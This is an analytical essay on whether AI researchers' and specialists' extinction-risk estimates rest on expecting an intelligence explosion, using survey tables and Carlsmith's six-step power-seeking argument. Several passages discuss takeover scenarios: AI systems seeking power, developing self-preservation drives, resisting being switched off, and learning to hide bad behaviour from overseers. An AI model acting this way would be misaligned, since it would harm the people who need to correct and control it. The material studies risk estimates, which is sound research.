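About a third of the 2023 respondents answered one of three questions on the subject. For one question, 299 people read a short argument and judged whether it was "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could within five years make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full range of answers.

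| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even", but more people doubted the argument (47%) than found it likely (29%). The answers were spread evenly, with about as many respondents dismissing the argument outright as choosing "about even".

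The other two questions asked people to suppose that HLMI exists. One asked whether technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, as a result of machine intelligence. The other asked whether there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, compares their medians with those from 2016.

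| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | About even | About even | About even |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These questions measure different beliefs. The argument about a feedback loop is close to what Good meant by an intelligence explosion, but it is only about what the loop *could* do, so a person might call it correct and still not expect an explosion. The question about vastly superhuman AI measures beliefs about takeoff speed imperfectly, because AI Impacts also counts machines that are vastly cheaper than people without being vastly more capable.

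The median researcher thought a takeoff within two years was unlikely and one within thirty years was more likely than not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom Thorstad criticizes, had in mind a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

### How likely they think extinction is

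Nearly everyone who finished the 2023 survey estimated the risk of something like extinction twice. In one question, they supposed that HLMI exists and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person also got one of three versions of a more direct question.

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
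|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column both as the share who gave "at least" 10% and as the share who gave more than 10%. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% on the question about control, the median answer would have been above 10%.

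The question about control produced the highest estimates, which makes little sense, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the groups were random samples of the same population and should have given lower estimates for the narrower event. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Describing runaway self-improvement might have the same effect, and an intelligence explosion could then seem to matter to people's estimates only because a survey had mentioned it.

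These figures also cover a broader outcome than the existential catastrophe that FRI's participants forecast. "Severe disempowerment" includes futures in which billions of people survive without any say in what happens. Only one version of the survey question sets a deadline.

### What the totals imply about individuals

The critics' claim is about whether the researchers who expect an explosion are the ones who fear extinction. The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper reports the two sets of answers separately, with no cross-tabulation or correlation. The totals alone show little about how the two beliefs are related, but they do rule out some possibilities.

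In a group of 100 researchers that matched the 2023 results exactly, 29 would think the explosion argument is likely to be correct. We can call them believers and the other 71, including those who answered "about even", doubters. Forty-seven of the 100 would be worried, meaning they put the risk from AI advances at 10% or more. All three rows of this table fit those totals.

| Relation between the beliefs | Worried believers | Worried doubters |
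|---|---|---|
| As positive as possible | 29 of 29 | 18 of 71 |
| None | 14 of 29 | 33 of 71 |
| As negative as possible | 0 of 29 | 47 of 71 |

In the top row, everyone who thinks an explosion is likely is worried, compared with only a quarter of those who doubt it, which is what the critics would expect. In the bottom row, nobody who thinks an explosion is likely is worried. A survey that published only totals would report the same results in both cases, with 29% thinking an explosion is likely and 47% worried.

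But even in the top row, 18 of the 47 worried people, more than a third, don't think the explosion argument is likely to be correct. This is the minimum, since only 29 people do think so. Allowing for sampling error, the minimum is between 12 and 24 people in every hundred. So not everyone with a high estimate thinks an explosion is probable.

A weaker version of the critics' claim could still be true. If people who answered "about even" count as believers, there are 53 believers, and they could include all 47 worried people. A person's high estimate of extinction risk can also come from an explosion they consider unlikely. Someone who gives an explosion a 30% chance, and extinction a 35% chance if it happens, puts the risk from an explosion alone at 10.5%.

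The 2023 survey allows a similar comparison for the argument that needs no explosion. In it, 1,322 people read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a highly capable system may pursue goals that don't quite match human values, and will try to preserve itself and acquire resources to achieve them. The summary does not mention self-improvement. Forty-one percent said that it pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Together they make up 54%, so at least a quarter of researchers take Russell's argument this seriously without thinking the explosion argument likely to be correct. Importance and likelihood are different scales, and a researcher might call a problem important because it wastes money or annoys users. Still, some of the AI researchers who share Russell's concern do not expect an explosion.

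Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 26% thought that AI could already improve itself recursively, with each system helping to build a better one, and another 21% expected this within two years. Together, these groups include about 49 people. Only about ten of the 103 researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, so at least 39 of the 49 did not expect such an outcome.

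The 39 may still have been worried, because Cybernews asked what effect people expected, and someone who puts extinction at 20% can still expect things to go well. In the same poll, 30% called it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Many researchers evidently see self-improvement as dangerous without expecting it to end badly. The sample was too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

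### When expectations changed, did the fear change too?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. Fear of extinction should have grown if it came mainly from expecting powerful AI soon.

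In the next round, the predicted HLMI date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and this time the estimated risk of extinction or disempowerment also rose slightly.

Neither change is strong evidence. The question about extremely bad outcomes is conditional on HLMI existing, so an earlier expected date can affect the answer only indirectly, for example by leaving less time for safety research. The 2022 survey also drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six venues, although the 2023 respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest. Between the surveys, ChatGPT came out, governments began to discuss regulation, and two widely publicised letters warned about AI. Some of those events might have made people expect AI sooner while reassuring them that somebody was paying attention, as three of FRI's concerned participants said had happened to them.

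The median estimates of the chance of an explosion did not change between 2022 and 2023, while the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell by about a third. This suggests that something other than belief in an explosion caused the fall. However, a median can stay the same while other answers change, especially when respondents answer in bands twenty percentage points wide.

Comparing groups of researchers does show an association between timelines and risk. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. But this association need not hold within each region, and researchers educated in Asia may also differ from others in age, field, language or the news they read.

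### What the public data could show

Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, and in December 2024 AI Impacts released the code for a new analysis of the 2023 survey. Anyone can now calculate the missing correlation if enough people answered both questions.

Nearly all of the 299 people who judged the explosion argument in the AI Impacts survey also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. With that many people, a correlation would be accurate to within about 0.12, enough to distinguish a moderate link from none. The direct extinction questions are less useful because fewer of the 299 answered each one. AI Impacts assigned questions at random at each stage, independently of earlier stages, which would have split the 299 into one group of about 150 and two of about 75.

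The sample is larger for timelines, with 1,714 people giving a forecast for HLMI. Half of them named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. People who named years expected an even chance of HLMI in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Analysts should examine the two groups separately, because mixing them would confuse a difference in question wording with a difference in belief.

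The most revealing comparison may be between answers about takeoff speed and answers about extremely bad outcomes. Both questions suppose that HLMI exists, which removes much of the ambiguity in FRI's conditional forecasts, where supposing rapid growth also meant supposing that powerful AI arrived early. The 282 people who answered the takeoff question gave separate probabilities for two years and thirty years. If the two-year probabilities correlated with higher risk estimates and the thirty-year probabilities did not, that would suggest that people fear a sudden takeoff in particular.

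It would also help to check how likely the same people thought an extremely good outcome was. In the 2023 survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and many who thought bad outcomes were likely also gave good ones a high probability. If people who believe in an intelligence explosion gave higher probabilities to both extremes, a general expectation of upheaval might explain their greater fear of extinction.

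Noise in the answers would make any link look weaker than it is. Suppose half of the variation in answers to each question reflects a stable belief and the other half reflects mood, haste or a misreading. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.3. A weak correlation would therefore not refute the critics, though one very close to zero would be hard for them to explain.

The random assignment also allows a small experiment. Chance alone decided which 299 people read the explosion argument, and they read it before the extinction question at the end. Comparing their extinction estimates with everyone else's would therefore show whether reading the argument raised them, and shared outlooks could not explain the difference. But a paragraph in the middle of a fifteen-minute survey is unlikely to change many minds, and with 299 readers, an effect of a percentage point or two would be indistinguishable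 from random variation. The comparison would also test the effect of reading the argument, which is different from the effect of believing it.

### Who answered and what they understood

The response rate for AI Impacts' surveys of researchers was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the estimates would be too high.

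Grace replies that response rates like these are normal for surveys sent to so many people. The 2023 invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. She also calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who quit were the least worried and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

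That calculation covers only people who started the survey, a small minority of those invited. For the rest, her best evidence is about motives for taking part. She looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since interest in that subject presumably wasn't why they filled in a long questionnaire. Their median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, which makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result. This is weaker evidence about researchers who stay away because they think the whole subject is silly, although Grace guesses from a tiny poll of people who declined that there are few of them.

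Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and who might therefore give short timelines and a high chance of an explosion. But a biased sample distorts overall percentages more easily than it distorts the relation between two beliefs. If too many worried people took part, the 47% would be too high, but a correlation would change only if the two beliefs were related differently among people who didn't take part.

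Question wording is a more serious problem, because some of the answers hardly look like stable beliefs. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for an even chance of automation was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations. In the next survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Automating every task should allow machines to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much, but they mention that respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Two researchers could seem to have very different timelines only because they read different questions.

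The wording of AI Impacts' extinction question has also drawn criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to it and argues that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present problems such as discrimination and privacy. The result was very different in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which let respondents name their own worries. Only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and 11% named malicious use.

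The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about fraud. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace also concedes part of the criticism, saying that it can mislead to report estimates simply as the "risk of extinction" when some respondents wrote in about other disasters.

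Another objection is that AI researchers have no special ability to predict the future. Grace and colleagues accept that the predictions are not a reliable guide, but they think researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. For explaining disagreement, the accuracy of the forecasts matters less than whether respondents had thought about the questions before, and many had not. In 2023, only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and just under 8% had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive.

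That makes the answers about an explosion hard to interpret. Respondents who chose "about even" may have made a considered judgement, or they may have meant "I don't know". The survey also presented the case for an explosion without any objections like Thorstad's, and respondents new to the argument had a few minutes at most to think of such objections themselves.

But respondents' inexperience also counts against the critics. People who had discussed the subject a few times at most are unlikely to have worked through Bostrom's argument, yet half of them put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Their estimates may have come from films, newspapers or a general sense that powerful technologies are dangerous. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so if familiarity with the idea of an explosion makes AI researchers more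 afraid, the effect is small.

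## Which scenarios and premises carry specialists' estimates

Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had thought little about extinction beforehand. People who work on AI risk have often thought about it for years, and several studies have asked them how they expect a catastrophe to happen or which steps of an argument they accept. If the critics are right, these specialists should attribute most of the danger to an intelligence explosion.

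### How safety researchers divided up the catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The survey was sent in August 2020, and 75 researchers replied.

| Scenario | What happens |
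|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and once capable enough they wipe out humanity or take away all its influence over the future |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence |
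| War | AI makes a war between humans worse |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe |

Only the superintelligence scenario requires rapid growth in capabilities. Specialists gave it a median share of the probability between 10% and 12.5%, and the medians for the other four named scenarios were in the same range. The largest median, 20%, was for "other scenarios", most of which nobody had described in public. The mean for superintelligence was between 15% and 25%, so on average these specialists assigned at least three-quarters of the probability to the other categories.

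*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, from the following year, reports that safety and strategy researchers gave median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions about the risk. If someone put the total risk at 30% and attributed 12.5% of it to superintelligence, that scenario would account for less than 4 percentage points, and ruling it out would still leave about 26.

This counts against the idea that most specialists fear a single system that suddenly takes over. It is weaker evidence about their views on intelligence explosions in general, because a researcher who expects many AIs to improve one another at explosive speed would probably have chosen the influence-seeking scenario, whose description does not specify a speed. Clarke and colleagues also warn that the scenarios overlap and that readers should interpret the results cautiously. Respondents gave a median rating of 2 when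 asked how certain they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 0 meant they had answered at random.

Individual estimates varied widely around the group averages. A quarter of respondents gave superintelligence 5% or less, a quarter gave it 20% or more, and at least one gave it 70% or more. So the critics' account may fit a minority of specialists quite well.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario, the one closest to Bostrom's argument, less likely than when they entered the field. They may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, without changing their minds about takeoff speed. Still, they had kept working on AI risk. Anyone who stopped believing in the superintelligence scenario and stopped worrying altogether had probably left the field, and so would not have received the survey.

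### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts to find which beliefs go with concern about AI. "P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and many of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

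Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

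None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed or self-improvement. Two touched on timelines, and safety researchers differed from academics on both. These are the average ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
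| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 |

The gaps on the two timeline statements are more than twice as large as those on whether AI will have its own goals or drives. That gives some support to a version of the critics' claim based on timelines. But every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The statement that AGI is too far away "to be worth worrying about" also combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry.

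Field puts more weight on familiarity with the safety literature. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results show that 21% knew it fairly well or better and 63% had at most heard of it.) Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but it is just as plausible that people who are already worried read them.

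In an experiment within the study, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four texts. These included an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which extrapolates recent progress to a dramatic near future, and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

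### The six steps of Carlsmith's argument

Estimates for each premise of a single argument show more directly where specialists and superforecasters disagree. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the power-seeking argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand what gaining power over humans would allow them to do.

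Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, later asked a group of superforecasters to forecast the same steps. They worked alone, then debated as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at a realistic cost | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
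| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 8 |
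| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, that people would want to deploy it, and that making it safe would be hard. If they had differed only on these first three steps, the superforecasters' overall estimate of the risk would have been about twice his.

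The gap between the superforecasters' estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the last three steps. On a logarithmic scale, step 5 accounts for about 65% of it, step 4 for 30% and step 6 for 27%. These add up to more than 100% because the first three steps narrow the gap. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 40% for step 5 and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise from 0.21% to 1.7%. If they instead became certain of step 1, it would rise only to 0.26%.

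Step 6 is largely a question of ethics. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than the definition in FRI's 2023 collaboration. A forecaster might think that a future run by AI could still be good, and evidence about how fast AI improves wouldn't settle whether it could.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also exaggerates the gap. When the superforecasters estimated the whole scenario directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their six medians. Carlsmith's original overall estimate was 5%, so on this measure the gap is fivefold. The product of a group's medians for each step doesn't have to equal its median for the whole scenario, and forecasters may not fully assume the earlier steps when they judge the later ones.

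The superforecasters gave a much higher figure on another question. If AGI arrived by 2070, they thought there was a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The extra 130 years probably explain part of the difference. Like the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, these superforecasters may have expected AI to need a long time to displace people.

### Reviewers who agreed about timelines and little else

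Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, also asked specialists and philosophers to review his report, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows four of the twelve, who reached their estimates in very different ways. Its columns are Carlsmith's six steps in order.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
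|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |

Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, gave nearly the same probability that the dangerous kind of AI would be possible by 2070, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Replacing only Thorstad's answers to steps 3 and 5 with Kokotajlo's would raise Thorstad's estimate to about 3%.

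Thorstad gave step 3 a probability of one in a thousand. He explains this kind of doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he argues that the power-seeking argument needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. That objection would apply however fast AI's abilities grew.

Wallace, a philosopher, supports the critics better, at least if their claim is about timelines. He gave step 1 a probability of only 10%. With Carlsmith's 65%, his overall estimate would be about 11%, twice Carlsmith's own. Aschenbrenner also had long timelines when he wrote his review, but adopting Carlsmith's figure for step 1 would raise his overall estimate only from 0.5% to 1.4%, because he doubted the later steps too.

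Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. Like Teshi in the 2023 collaboration, he worried that splitting an argument into many steps biases the total downwards.

### Where a fast takeoff could be hiding

Carlsmith argues that serious risks from AI can arise without a takeoff. He distinguishes five things that people mean by the term: fast progress, progress that breaks with the historical trend, progress that leaves one group far ahead of everyone else, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks any of them could make an important difference, but his argument assumes none of them.

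Estimates for step 1 may still depend on the premise. Someone might expect powerful AI by 2070 only because they expect weaker AI to automate the research that leads to it. Carlsmith's 65% draws on Cotra's model, Metaculus forecasts and a survey of experts, and some of those forecasters may well have had self-improvement in mind. But the superforecasters gave step 1 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so the premise's role in step 1 can't explain why he was more worried than they were.

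The argument for extinction that Cappelen and Goldstein set out in *AI Survival Stories* has an explicit growth premise, that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful. Its other premise is that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Someone who thinks progress will stall for good can reject the argument, but expecting slow progress isn't enough, because the argument doesn't depend on how long the improvement takes.

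Takeoff speed matters more at step 5, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most. Whether people can stop a misbehaving AI before it has too much power depends partly on how much time they have. Reviewers with very different estimates considered takeoff speed when judging whether humans could recover. Aschenbrenner gave this step 20% because he thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose overall estimate was above 77%, thought a sudden takeoff was more plausible than Carlsmith did.

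Different expectations about takeoff speed could in principle explain the whole gap at step 5, but only if Carlsmith saw almost no danger in slower progress. Suppose everyone agreed that humanity would certainly lose power in a fast takeoff and had a 2% chance of losing it in a slow one. The superforecasters' 5% would then imply a 3% chance of a fast takeoff, and Carlsmith's 40% would imply a 39% chance.

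His report suggests otherwise. Gradual progress should produce what he calls warning shots, early failures small enough to contain, but he gives three reasons why they might not be enough, all of which apply even if takeoff lasts decades. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may teach a system only to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems will be better at hiding bad behaviour, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some developers will carry on regardless, for profit or because they fear a rival. He compares this with climate change, where a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s but didn't lead to a solution.

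Neither Carlsmith nor the superforecasters gave separate figures for step 5 under fast and slow takeoffs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Those two figures would test the critics' claim better than any published so far.

### What surveys of specialists asked in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies come closer to measuring beliefs about rapid growth and about risk in the same people. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected estimates from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. They estimated the date of AGI and the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AGI was defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The median risk estimate was 25%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

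People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, as the critics would predict. But the correlation between the expected date and the risk estimate was −0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero. The narrow range of dates may have weakened the correlation, since half of the respondents chose a year between 2031 and 2036. The survey didn't ask about takeoff speed, so this result applies only to timelines.

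Some respondents commented on how capable AI will become rather than how quickly. One expected companies and countries to compete to produce superintelligence, and could not see how humans would keep control of something so much more intelligent than they are. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Self-improvement is much more prominent in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable talking about an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from that automation, though they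 disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

This study supports the critics more than any other study of specialists. In 2020, a sudden takeover was one scenario among several. Five years later, most of these interviewees put the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion near the top of their worries. But the interviews were about automated AI research, so the subject was bound to come up. Interviewees also gave no probabilities of extinction that could be compared with their views on takeoff. They worried most often that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. A person can fear that a company or government will use self-improving AI to dominate everyone else without thinking that the AI will kill everyone.

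### Who becomes a specialist

Few people who think AI is harmless, or that powerful AI is a century away, make a career of AI safety. Studies of specialists therefore overstate both the average risk estimate and how soon people expect AGI, as a commenter on the 2026 summit survey pointed out.

Selection can also distort the relation between the two beliefs. For example, 100 people might be divided equally into four groups, according to whether they expect AGI early or late and whether they think it would be dangerous or safe. The two beliefs are unrelated in this population. If the 25 who expect safe AGI at a late date see no reason to attend a summit, and the other 75 all go, then everyone there who expects AGI late thinks it dangerous, compared with only half of those who expect it early. A survey at the summit would show that people with short timelines were *less* worried. The weak correlation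 among real safety leaders might therefore hide a stronger one among people in general.

A shared community has the opposite effect, because newcomers may pick up both beliefs from the same colleagues. Another commenter called the summit survey an echo chamber, in which organisers invited people who largely shared an outlook, recommended memos by its central figures and then polled the attendees. One organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was small, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The commenter was mainly objecting to how risks were prioritised, but the same process could affect estimates of risk and timelines.

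Community pressure may also lower estimates. A commenter on the 2021 survey of safety and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an August 2020 survey, apparently the one by Clarke and colleagues, for fear of making the community look weird. The commenter gave them anyway, but others may have reported lower probabilities than they believed.

Specialists may also misjudge what their community believes. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought most of their colleagues did. A newcomer who defers to this supposed consensus would adopt a shorter timeline than the community holds.

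## What happened to risk estimates when AI progress beat the forecasts

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people once, but changes in their answers over time can also test the critics' claim. If people's estimates of extinction risk follow their beliefs about capability growth, the estimates should rise when AI improves faster than those people expected. Since 2022, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. It is much harder to say whether their risk estimates rose as a result, because researchers have rarely asked the same people about both risk and capability growth more than once.

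### How far AI outran the tournament's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, more than the 59 that participants debated, presumably because it counts each date and outcome as a separate question.

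Four of the AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
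| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The Olympiad result came about five years before the AI experts' median forecast and ten years before the superforecasters'. The experts also gave two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did to benchmark scores as high as the ones AI reached. This qualifies FRI's earlier conclusion that the two groups hardly differed on the benchmarks, although their central forecasts may have been close.

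Suppose an observer trusted both groups equally in 2022. Multiplying the four ratios together would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that treats the four results as independent. They probably had one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so odds of about 3 to 1 are more reasonable. Weighting the groups' estimates of extinction risk by those odds would raise the observer's estimate from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this small increase assumes that people who foresaw higher test scores are also better judges of extinction risk.

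The climate questions give reason to doubt that assumption. Forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 32 times the true figure and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both cases the experts were further off because they expected faster change, the same tendency that made the experts on AI more accurate. Most of the climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so their mistakes don't discredit the AI forecasts. But they do show that a habit of expecting rapid progress can look like insight in a field where progress turns out to be fast.

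Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly.

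### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

FRI concluded that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk because the correlations between them were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

With all 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly

1.96 / √(169 − 3) ≈ 0.15

A result near zero therefore rules out a strong link between accuracy and worry, but not a weak one. Luck in the scores makes a link even harder to detect. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and a study of this size would miss it about one time in four. Misses would be more likely if some participants skipped questions.

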